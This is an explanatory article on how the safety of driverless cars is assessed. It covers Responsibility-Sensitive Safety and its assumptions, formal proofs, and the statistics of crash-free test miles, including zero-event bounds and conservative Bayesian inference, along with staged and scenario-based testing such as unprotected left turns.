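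If every road user obeyed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions. On a real road only some cars obey the rules, so the proof shows only that a car that does won't be responsible for a collision. Under RSS, responsibility falls on whoever failed to make the proper response. For example, if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when a car is too close to stop, the car hits her but isn't responsible under RSS. RAND's comparison of launch dates counted deaths regardless of blame, so a fleet that was never responsible for a collision under RSS could still do badly by RAND's measure.

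In some crashes, nobody involved is clearly responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance on a motorway, and the lead car swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. To be sure of stopping in time, the following car would have needed its full braking distance, which is about 45 m at 30 m/s even with very strong braking of 10 m/s². Drivers often leave less than that. RSS lets the following car assume that the driver ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that driver hasn't, the following car may crash despite obeying every rule, while the driver who caused the problem avoids the collision.

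### What the proof takes for granted

RSS applies to decisions, so the proof assumes that the car has perceived the road correctly. If the perception module misses a truck, the software doesn't calculate the gap to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object in at least two independent ways. If each method missed one object in 10,000 and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same object once in 100 million. But their failures might be related, since thick fog could affect both methods at once.

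Friction is also hard to know in advance. Suppose the following car in the example keeps its 43 m gap because its software assumes guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², but a slippery patch cuts that to 2 m/s². The formula is still correct, but with the true braking value it gives a gap of 101 m. If the lead car is still on good tarmac and brakes at 8 m/s², the following car will hit it at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

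Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how often such numbers could be wrong. Brakes wear out, overheat and get wet. A downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn and have less left for braking. This also supports Davnall's preference for braking in a straight line. The lead car's brakes are uncertain too, because its owner may have fitted better ones. In snow, the lead car may be braking on a cleared strip while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

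A car that always assumed the worst conditions would leave a much longer gap than anyone would want on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The gap was about 40 m when both cars had good brakes and a good surface, but 727 m when the following car was on ice and the lead car might brake harder than 1 g.

They also found a case in which the formula fails even with correct inputs. It compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the following car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4 m/s². With the other values as before, the formula requires no gap. But the following car accelerates for half a second before braking, while the lead car is already slowing. It gains 2.4 m on the lead car before their speeds match,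 so it needs at least that much space. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for such cases. Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, funded their work and employed Weast, so they had reason to repair RSS rather than discard it.

They propose handling varying conditions by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small regions, or "micro-ODDs", and proving each one safe separately. One might cover flat, dry divided highways at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover icy hills. Engineers calculate the gap for each region from the worst values possible there, so ice on a hill no longer lengthens the gap required on a dry highway. The car switches regions as conditions change, and it can switch early. For example, it might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it hasn't detected ice.

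The scheme links proofs to staged testing of real cars. On a track, engineers can recreate the worst case for each region and check that the car stops in the calculated distance. Koopman and colleagues also suggest starting with a car that stays below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, then raising its speed one region at a time as engineers prove and test each one.

The car can still be in a different region from the one its software has selected. Black ice on a road that looks dry would cause this mismatch. If the tyres reach the ice halfway through an emergency stop, the car won't have enough distance left to stop, even if the software switches regions. Developers have to estimate the probability of such mismatches from evidence about real roads.

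Response time can also vary. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) studied cars that send some of their planning over a wireless network to a remote computer, which makes the response slower and less regular. In the worked example, a response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 would add 19 m to the safe gap. Their software checks whether the gap is long enough for the slower response time. If it is too short for that but still long enough for the car's own computer to take over, the software prepares the switch. If the gap shrinks further, that computer takes over and makes the proper response. They tested the method in simulation and on a real car.

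The remaining numbers are partly a matter of policy. A larger B means that fewer drivers will brake harder than the software allows for, but it also requires longer gaps. If B were infinite, every car would need enough room to stop as if the one ahead were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what every road user may expect of the others. The rule still trades safety against delay, but a published number makes that trade-off open to debate.

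IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the behaviour of other road users that a safety model must make assumptions about in a set of common driving situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It applies to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and to other models. But it does not set values for those assumptions, so two companies can both follow the standard and keep very different following distances.

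### A proof that a computer checked

People make mistakes in long proofs, and RSS has dozens of definitions. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) rebuilt part of the argument in KeYmaera X, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. They modelled two cars in one lane. While the gap was safe, the cars could choose any acceleration within their limits, and when it wasn't, they had to make the proper response. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the cars never collide, whether one follows the other or they drive towards each other.

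Their proof for following traffic rests on a condition that holds throughout the drive: if the rear car braked at b and the front car at B, the rear car would stop behind the front one. They also proved that the RSS gap is the shortest that works, because if the cars start any closer together, the worst reasonable behaviour leads to a crash. A company that wants shorter gaps therefore has to show that its cars respond faster or brake harder, or persuade the regulator to lower B.

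The proof applies only when b is smaller than B, so it doesn't cover the case that Koopman and colleagues found, where the following car has the better brakes. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for later work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the same argument doesn't easily extend to sideways movement. They also left out tyre friction, because with it the equations of motion would no longer have exact solutions.

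A sound model doesn't help if the car's software doesn't follow it. Strauss and Mitsch showed how to prove that a particular controller makes only choices that the model permits, and that translating the controller into Python preserves that property. Their translation proof treats computer arithmetic as exact, although real computers round numbers.

They also derived a monitor, a program that compares a car's behaviour with the model as the car drives. In one simulation, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating when it should have begun the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that moment, when the proper response would still have prevented a crash, but the controller kept accelerating and the cars collided. In a real car, a monitor could also detect that the brakes were slowing the car less than the model predicts, though on the slippery patch in the worked example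 that warning would come too late.

### Weighing outcomes or ranking rules

RSS limits what a car may do, but it doesn't determine whether the car should overtake or how fast it should pass a school. Roff expects automated cars to make such choices with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a mathematical model made up of possible states of the world, possible actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward or penalty for each result. The car can't observe the true state, so its software keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it as sensor readings arrive. It then looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over the long term.

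On a street lined with parked cars, a well-designed POMDP could make a driverless car more careful than RSS requires. The software might give a very low probability to a child standing behind the next parked car and slow down a little. If a ball rolled into the road, that probability would jump and the car would slow sharply. Under RSS as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe it, a car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't run out. It has to respond once she is visible, but by then it may be too close to stop.

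But a POMDP provides no comparable guarantee, and exact solutions quickly become impossible to compute. If a car can choose among 10 forward and 10 sideways accelerations, it has 100 options at each step and 10²⁰ possible sequences over 10 steps. Engineers use approximations instead, and Roff points out that these may not find the best action. A POMDP also needs a figure for the cost of an injury, like the $20 million in the van example. If the figure is too low, the software may risk an injury to save a few seconds, whereas RSS prohibits an unsafe gap however much time it would save.

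Developers can combine rewards with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) by using a planner that seeks the highest reward among the actions RSS allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take this approach. Their planner may earn rewards for comfort and progress along the route, while RSS limits the commands it can send to the steering and brakes.

A third method ranks rules by importance, so no one has to decide how much damage is equivalent to an injury. Censi, a co-author of the proposal for commonsense tests, has helped develop these ranked sets of rules, called rulebooks. The software scores how badly each possible path would break each rule. It chooses the path that does best on the most important rule and uses lower rules only to break ties. If avoiding injury ranks above avoiding damage, the car in the earlier example will hit the van rather than accept even a tiny risk of injuring the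 cyclist.

Anyone can read the ranking and object to it, which is harder with a long list of rewards. But a strict ranking can have absurd results. If a delivery van blocks the lane and the rule against crossing the centre line ranks above the rule to make progress, the car will wait until the van moves. All driving carries some risk of injury, so a car that ranked even the smallest reduction in that risk above every other aim would never set off. The designers have to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which is a tradeoff much like the one the ranking was meant to avoid.

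### From one lane to a junction

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first prove that cars following their rules never collide on a road where all the lanes run side by side. Bends don't affect the argument, because positions are measured along and across the lane, but junctions do because two routes cross or merge there. From the main road, a car approaching on a side road seems to be moving sideways very fast, so the basic rules would make main-road traffic slow down for drivers who were about to stop at the junction anyway.

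They therefore add the idea of priority and define three ways in which two cars on different routes can be safely apart:

- A car without priority can still stop before it enters the other car's route.
- One car is ahead, and the other can stop behind it if it brakes hard.
- The two cars can't reach any shared point at the same time.

A car with priority may drive normally while the other car can still stop. But if a driver runs a red light and gets stuck in the middle of the junction, the third rule requires a car with a green light to brake if it has room.

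Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that it is easy to verify that their induction still works with these definitions. Their argument is much shorter than the one for parallel lanes, and Strauss and Mitsch's computer-checked proof doesn't cover crossing routes. The mathematical support is therefore weaker for junctions, where driving decisions are also harder.

The car also needs more information at intersections and roundabouts. Dehler and colleagues note that distances along the car's own lane aren't enough there, and the software has to consider the paths of the other vehicles. A driver may turn without signalling, so when another driver's route is unclear, RSS requires a response that is safe for every route she might take. If a building hides the side road, the car has to assume a top speed for anyone who might emerge, and the proof doesn't cover a driver who exceeds it.

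The ADS also has to determine who has priority. RSS takes priority as given, but in practice it depends on signs, lights, road markings and sometimes a police officer's hand signals. If the ADS wrongly assigns a stop sign to the other road, it can follow every RSS rule for a car with priority and still drive into someone's path. A company that extends its service from a simple road to city streets can keep relying on the proof for cars that follow one another in a lane. At junctions, it also needs test evidence that its cars can determine priority correctly.

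## What accident-free test miles can and cannot prove

Road tests measure a car's safety directly, without a model of its decisions. But serious crashes are rare, so even a dangerous car can drive many miles without one. A formula converts a crash-free record into an upper limit on the crash rate. The limit becomes useful fairly soon for minor collisions, but for deaths it stays too high to be reassuring until a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

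### The zero-event bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability r of a certain event, such as an injury crash, in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The chance that it drives n miles without the event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1 million event-free miles, the limit is 3 events per million miles, or one per 333,000 miles. Doubling the distance halves the limit.

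The 95% confidence level means that a car with a rate exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of finishing the test without an event. It isn't the probability that the car's rate is below the limit. If 100 companies each tested such a car, about five would still finish without an event.

Kalra and Paddock used the formula in reverse, to find how far a car would have to drive to match human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. The task is much easier for more common events:

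| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the car really is 20% safer and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting it. These distances are much longer because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer car about 99. Kalra and Groves's early-launch policy requires only a 10% improvement, which would take about 51 billion miles to detect by the same formula.

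A test that allows no deaths also rejects many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the car needs about 435 million miles in total to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A failed test therefore means that there is not yet enough evidence for that claim, not that the car is more dangerous.

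Even the human figures are uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that injuries are underreported by 25% and crashes by 60%. A company that reports every minor collision would therefore look worse than it is when compared with human drivers in police data. Human driving also changes over time. In 1994, for example, the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

### Why Mobileye's figures differ from RAND's

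Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye gave their own proof that mileage is a poor test. Their Lemma 1 concerns an event with probability p per hour, where p is below 0.1. A test lasting 1/p hours would contain one such event on average, but the lemma shows that the chance of seeing none is at least e^(−2), or about 14%. For a rare event the true chance is about 37%, and the lemma gives a lower figure because its proof uses a loose inequality. A test of 1/p hours therefore can't reliably distinguish a car that crashes at rate p from one that never crashes.

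By one estimate, human driving leads to one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 mph. It also assumes that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles.

Two choices explain why the figure of 30 million miles is so much lower than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. First, one fatal accident per 30 million miles is 3.3 per 100 million, about three times the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Second, a car with that rate would have one fatal accident on average in 30 million miles, whereas the 95% bound requires a distance in which it would have three on average. Multiplying 30 million by both factors gives about 275 million.

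Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe 30 million miles as enough evidence that a car matches human drivers, but their own lemma implies that it isn't. A car twice as dangerous as their human driver would still have a 14% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive 90 million miles without one. Their 30 billion miles for showing that a car is a thousand times safer than a human driver would likewise become 90 billion.

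### What a 50,000-mile stage rules out

Suppose a regulator requires 50,000 miles of testing before it grants the next permit. If the car completes them without an event, the bound is 3 / 50,000, or one event per 16,700 miles. The human death rate is about one per 92 million miles, which is 5,500 times lower.

| True rate of the event | Chance of 50,000 miles without it |
|---|---|
| One per 5,000 miles | 0.005% |
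| One per 16,700 miles | 5% |
| One per 50,000 miles | 37% |
| One per 526,000 miles (human reported crashes) | 91% |
| One per 92 million miles (human deaths) | 99.95% |

The stage is therefore useful for finding frequent faults. If a car runs a red light every 5,000 miles, the testers will almost certainly see it. But a car that killed someone every million miles, about 92 times the human rate, would have a 95% chance of passing without a death. As with a fixed test, failing the stage is a reason to reject a car, but passing it doesn't show that the car rarely kills.

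A test driver makes accident-free miles harder to interpret, because she may prevent the accidents that testers want to count. If she brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to work out whether the car would have hit someone or stopped by itself. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the same problem for a safety monitor, a program that can override the car's main software. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a real danger. They found that if a log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the log cautiously.

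Takeovers by test drivers provide more data than crashes because they happen far more often, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to using them as a measure of safety. They argue that a company can keep the number low by testing on quiet roads, and that the faults behind common near misses may not be the ones that cause rare disasters. A better car may also make its driver less attentive, so she might take over less often partly because she no longer notices its mistakes.

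### Making earlier evidence count

The calculations above leave out any evidence gathered before the road test, such as simulations, track driving and design checks. Strigini (2021), a specialist in software reliability at City, University of London, concluded from RAND's figures that assessors have to consider everything they know about the car before it starts driving, and that even then they may not have enough evidence.

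Bayesian statistics provides a way to do this. The assessor expresses her belief about the car's failure rate as a set of probabilities, called a prior, and updates them as the miles accumulate. An ordinary prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, but no one knows enough to do that without inventing some of the details. When failures are very rare, those details can determine the answer.

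Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor needs to justify only one main claim: that the car meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ. She also sets a floor below which no real car's rate could fall, because tyres burst and engines fail. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the safety claim. If the claim is that the rate is no higher than p, and the car has driven n miles without a failure, her confidence is at least:

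θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good car only just meets the goal, and a bad car is only just worse than p. A much worse car would be easier to detect, because it would probably have failed during the test.

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula to a car whose makers aim to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The regulator wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The distances for prior confidence of 10% and 90% are theirs, and the other two follow from the formula:

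| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the safety goal needs a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, and one who is 95% confident needs no road test. With this method, much of the argument therefore depends on the assessor's prior confidence instead of road testing. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the original goal, however far the car drives.

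Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, have later turned out to be sound. A simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop could provide some of the confidence, since engineers can verify simple software more thoroughly than a neural network. Simulation can add more, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may predict the crash rate correctly for one version of the software and incorrectly for the next. If the new version sometimes makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would.

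There is no long record of driverless fleets to show that a car with this kind of evidence is usually 100 times safer than human drivers. A 90% prior is therefore a very strong claim, and the company making it benefits if others accept it. The method's main advantage is that it makes this claim explicit, so a regulator can ask why the prior is 90% rather than 50% and calculate how many more test miles the lower figure would require.

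The saving depends heavily on a clean record. Suppose the car with the 90% prior kills someone just after completing its 69 million miles. By the same method, it would need about 1.5 billion more death-free miles to restore the original claim. The worst-case prior now puts the 90% on a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. The exact figure depends on the assumed minimum rate of one death per 10¹⁵ miles. In practice the company would probably redesign the car, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that this could make the old data obsolete.

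### How a small fleet can justify a larger one

Regulators can assess a driverless car's safety one period at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft model might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, but a successful model eventually makes tens of millions of flights. The tests can't support a prediction over the model's whole lifetime, but the authority initially needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, they become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

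Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference to predict the chance that driverless cars will get through a limited future period without an accident. Starting on a small scale limits the harm if the prior was wrong, and safe operation supports a larger scale later.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's rate of serious crashes is low enough to ignore over the next few stages. If she is wrong, the rate could be anything, so call it q. After n crash-free miles, the chance that the next m miles are also crash-free is:

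[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

She then chooses the q that makes this chance lowest. Before any driving, the chance of a crash in the next stage could be as high as 10%. After a crash-free record as long as the next stage, it is at most 2.6%, and after a record ten times as long, at most 0.4%. The worst remaining case is a car of middling safety that crashes just rarely enough to have had no crash so far, since a terrible car would have crashed by now.

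The result supports expanding in proportion to the record so far. It also shows that bootstrapping is weakest in the first stage, which relies entirely on the assessor's prior. If she was overconfident, the people on the first streets bear the risk until she discovers her error. A test driver and a small fleet reduce that risk but don't remove it. Good luck in one stage can also lead a company to expose many more people in the next.

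Test miles are also not fully independent trials, because cars repeat the same routes and one rainy week affects a whole fleet. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that doubts about independence eventually undermine the confidence gained from a failure-free record. A very long run without accidents may partly reflect the same easy conditions repeated many times.

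### When the car moves to a new district

Both the zero-event bound and the simple version of bootstrapping assume that future driving resembles past driving. But the later stages are meant to widen the operational design domain (ODD), so this assumption tends to fail when the company wants to use its record.

Suppose a taxi has driven 1 million miles in District A without an injury crash, which limits its rate there to 3 per million miles. The company wants to expand to District B. There, 80% of the driving consists of the same situations in the same proportions as in A, and the other 20% involves tram tracks and steep hills, which A doesn't have. If a is the crash rate in familiar situations and b is the rate in new ones, the overall rate in B is:

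0.8a + 0.2b

The record from District A sets an upper limit on a but not on b, the crash rate among the trams and hills. If b is one crash per 10,000 miles, the taxi's overall rate could be as high as 22 crashes per million miles, seven times the limit from A.

The record from A can still save the company a lot of testing in B. Starting from scratch, it would need 1 million crash-free miles of ordinary driving in B to get the limit back to 3 per million. Only 200,000 of those miles would involve trams and hills, so the company can drive just those and use the record from A to claim the same overall limit. This works only if its engineers have identified every important difference between the districts. If they noticed the trams but overlooked a school where children cross between parked buses, the calculation would be wrong, and they couldn't detect the error from the calculation itself.

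Zhao and colleagues have a method for assessors who can't list the differences between City A and City B. The assessors state how confident they are that the car's death rate in B is no higher than in A. Suppose the car from the earlier example has completed its 69 million death-free miles in A. If the assessors are certain that B is no worse, the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million death-free miles in B, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed in A because the assessors had a strong prior claim about the car in A but have only a weaker, indirect one about B.

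A longer accident-free record in A helps only up to a point. Beyond that, it increases the number of miles needed in B. The worst remaining case is that the car is extremely safe in A but not in B, and more accident-free miles in A cannot rule that out.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter, when 14% of scenarios are adverse, to summer, when 9% are. They use this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones, with diminishing returns from further winter testing.

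Even this modest saving depends on the car moving from harder conditions to easier ones. Developers who start simple move in the opposite direction, such as from sunshine to snow or from suburbs to city centres, and can rarely claim that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Testing the hard conditions first would be better for carrying evidence forward, which is a good reason to include difficult scenarios in simulation and on closed courses.

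### Whether new software resets the count

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of planning code means driving the 30 billion miles again, because the change might have introduced a new fault. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) also notes that software updates can break the assumption of a constant failure rate.

The claim is right about what mileage alone can prove. But mileage alone can't prove anything about next week's driving either, even with identical software, because the roads might change. Every use of a past record needs some reason to think that the future will be similar. The strongest reply is therefore that an update should require new testing in proportion to the doubt it creates, and engineers often have good evidence about how much doubt that is.

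The reasoning in the district example also applies to software updates. Suppose an update changes only how the car turns across oncoming traffic, and such turns make up 20% of its driving situations. The old miles still put an upper bound on the estimated crash rate in the other 80%, so the company can concentrate its new testing on turns. But it needs evidence that the update has no effect elsewhere. Engineers can rerun old scenarios and compare the two versions' decisions, and changes are easier to contain if the software is divided into modules. If a company retrains an end-to-end network, however, the car's behaviour might shift anywhere, and much more of the old record would be in doubt.

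Perception is also easier to retest than planning. Engineers can run a new pedestrian-detection program on recordings from earlier drives and check which pedestrians it finds. A new planner changes where the car goes, and other drivers react to that, so old recordings don't show what would have happened. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this distinction and apply their claim about restarting the count only to planning and control.

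When engineers can't confine a software change to particular situations, the figures from Zhao and colleagues apply to the new version as they do to a new city. If assessors are 99% confident that the update made the car no worse, the car needs 19 million more death-free miles rather than 69 million. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that an unchanged backup system might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the main software changes. They call this a first approximation, because new software can make different mistakes, including some the backup can't catch.

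But small doubts about updates add up. If each of ten updates has a 1% chance of making the car worse, the assessors can be only about 90% confident that the tenth version is no worse than the original. With no other evidence about the tenth version, the car would need about 117 million death-free miles by the same formula. The company would do better to make a fresh safety argument for the current software. If that argument again justified 90% prior confidence in the goal, the car would need only 69 million miles.

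## How developers and regulators order the tests

A mileage total gives little information about any one situation, so developers also test cars scenario by scenario. They write a situation down, vary it in simulation, repeat part of it on a track, and then watch for it on the road. One example is the unprotected left turn, which in countries that drive on the right means turning across oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. Human drivers do this every day, but it requires judging what someone else will do.

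### One left turn at four levels of detail

The PEGASUS research project introduced describing test scenarios at different levels of detail. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, list four levels. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language. An abstract scenario expresses the same situation formally, as a set of conditions that must hold. A logical scenario adds parameters, each with a range of possible values, and a concrete scenario fixes every value.

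| Level | The left turn described at that level |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car turns left at a green light while another car approaches from the opposite direction. |
| Abstract | Car A starts in the left-turn lane and ends in the side street. Car B starts on the opposite side of the junction and drives straight on, across A's path. |
| Logical | B travels at 10 to 20 m/s and is 30 to 120 m from A's path when A reaches the front of its lane. |
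| Concrete | B travels at 15 m/s and is 70 m away. The road is dry, it is noon, and nobody is crossing the side street. |

An abstract scenario fixes the start and the end but not how the cars get from one to the other, so it covers many possible tests. In Bartocci and colleagues' overtaking example, one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, passes it on the left, and finishes 5 to 10 metres ahead. Their program, RoadLogic, searches for a sequence of moves that satisfies these conditions. A motion planner then turns the moves into realistic driving, and a monitor checks the finished simulation against the original description.

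The final check is useful because simulated drivers can spoil a test. If B, the simulated driver, brakes early and lets the test car A through, A would pass without having to judge the gap, even though the engineers meant to test that judgment.

### Choosing the values to simulate

Suppose car A is waiting at the front of its lane to turn across the lane of car B, which is approaching at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A accelerates at 2 m/s² and must travel 16 m for its rear bumper to clear B's lane. Distance from a standing start is ½at², so the turn takes √(2 × 16 / 2) = 4 seconds, during which B covers 60 m. If A sets off when B is 60 m away, it leaves the lane just as B arrives. An engineer who wants 1.5 seconds to spare has to make A wait unless B is at least 5.5 × 15 = 82.5 m away.

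If B is between 60 and 82.5 m away, A can cross without a collision but with less time to spare than the engineer wants. A program that checked only for collisions would pass the car in all these cases. It would also pass a car that never turned, so testers need a second measure, such as how long A waits when the gap is ample.

The most informative tests are close to the limit, because almost any software would go with B 120 m away and wait with B 30 m away. But Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, recommend including common scenarios as well, because the aim is to learn how the car performs across its whole operational design domain (ODD).

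The number of tests grows quickly with each added variable. Varying B's speed in steps of 1 m/s and its distance in steps of 5 m gives 11 × 19 = 209 combinations. Adding a pedestrian who steps into the side street at one of ten moments raises the total to 2,090. With three road surfaces and five kinds of lighting, it reaches 31,350. If each test lasts 20 seconds, one simulator running at normal speed would finish them in about a week, and a cluster of computers would take much less time. A track crew that needed five minutes for each test would take 327 eight-hour days. Engineers therefore run most variations in simulation and choose a small number for the track.

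### What the track and the road add

Developers choose track tests mainly according to what the simulator represents badly. A simple simulator gives A the exact speed of B, but a real car has to measure it. Suppose B is 90 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, but A's software estimates its speed as 15 m/s. At 15 m/s B would arrive in 6 seconds, so A sets off with an apparent margin of 2 seconds. B actually arrives in 4.5 seconds, which cuts the margin to 0.5 seconds. If A's motor also responds 0.3 seconds late, the margin falls to 0.2 seconds.

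The track is therefore well suited to turns whose outcome depends on sensors, tyres or delays, such as those where A must spot B against a low sun or pull away on a wet surface. The crew can use a target vehicle as B and park a truck to block A's view.

The crew should also repeat on the track some easy turns that A has already passed in simulation. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe validating the simulator's models as a challenge in itself, and it takes physical tests to do it. If A clears the lane in 4 seconds in simulation but takes 4.6 seconds on the track, the engineers need to correct the model and rerun the turns that were close to the limit.

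On a public road, engineers don't control what the other car does. Its driver may flash the headlights to let the driverless car go, speed up to beat the amber light, or turn right without signalling. The test driver watches for such behaviour and takes over if necessary. Engineers can record which gaps in traffic the driverless car accepts, how long it waits, and how often it brakes hard. They can also reconstruct an awkward turn in the simulator and vary it to produce hundreds of new tests from one encounter.

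Removing the test driver exposes a different kind of failure. If A stops halfway through the turn because its software fails to select an action, a test driver can drive it out of the junction. With nobody on board, A may block traffic until help arrives. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for test permits, calls this a "vehicle immobilization" if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car can have an excellent collision record in supervised testing and still be immobilized often.

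### Why complexity has no agreed scale

A developer who wants to move from simple scenarios to complex ones needs some way to rank them. A left turn can become harder in at least five ways:

| What changes | Easier turn | Harder turn |
|---|---|---|
| Number of road users | One oncoming car | A stream of cars, a cyclist and two pedestrians |
| Interaction | B keeps a steady speed | B slows down and may be giving way |
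| Visibility | A clear view of the road | A truck hides the oncoming lane |
| Speed | B at 10 m/s | B at 20 m/s |
| Rarity | B is an ordinary car | B is a fire engine on the wrong side of the road |

These factors have no common unit. One turn might involve a single fast car in fog, and another slow, heavy traffic on a clear day. Engineers could score each factor and add the scores, but the ranking would depend on how heavily they weighted fog relative to traffic.

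The factors also affect one another. Suppose a truck blocks A's view of the oncoming lane beyond 60 m, and A needs 4 seconds to turn. If traffic moves at 10 m/s, a car that has just come into view is 6 seconds away, so A has time to finish the turn. At 20 m/s the same car is only 3 seconds away, so A can't safely go even when the visible part of the lane is empty. If A could see 300 m, the higher speed wouldn't cause this problem. A scale that simply added points for speed and visibility wouldn't account for this interaction.

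How difficult a scenario is depends partly on the car. Fog is a smaller problem for a car with good radar than for one that relies on cameras, and the scenarios that are hard for either car may differ from those that are hard for a human driver. A ranking based on what people find hard could therefore put the tests in the wrong order.

Rarity describes how often a situation occurs rather than how hard it is to handle. A horse-drawn cart, for example, is rare on most city streets but slow and easy to avoid. The software may still fail to recognise one, because developers have few recordings of carts.

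Risk is easier to put on a single scale. Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply how often a scenario occurs by the probability that it leads to a crash and by the severity of the crash, then add up the results for the whole ODD. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 ordinary left turns a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash, and 1,000 left turns with a blocked view, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. The expected number of crashes is 0.01 a year from the ordinary turns and 0.05 from the blocked-view turns. If the crashes are equally severe, the blocked-view turns contribute five times as much risk, although the fleet makes only a hundredth as many of them.

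A developer could use this calculation to decide where more testing is worthwhile. It is less helpful for choosing the first tests, because the crash probabilities have to come from testing. The initial order therefore depends on engineering judgement.

### How nine companies combine the stages

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners about how their companies organise testing. Each came from a different company, and seven of the companies were large. The practitioners worked in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, in jobs ranging from system tester to managing director, and had 2 to 12 years' experience with automated driving. The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes, and the researchers grouped the answers into themes.

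The interviewees did not describe a fixed sequence of tests, because their plans depended on the function under test, its requirements, the operational design domain (ODD), the available data and the system's maturity. Automated parking, for example, needs different scenarios and test sites from motorway driving. Engineers chose simulation where they could, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They reserved physical tests for questions about hardware, delays or sensor behaviour.

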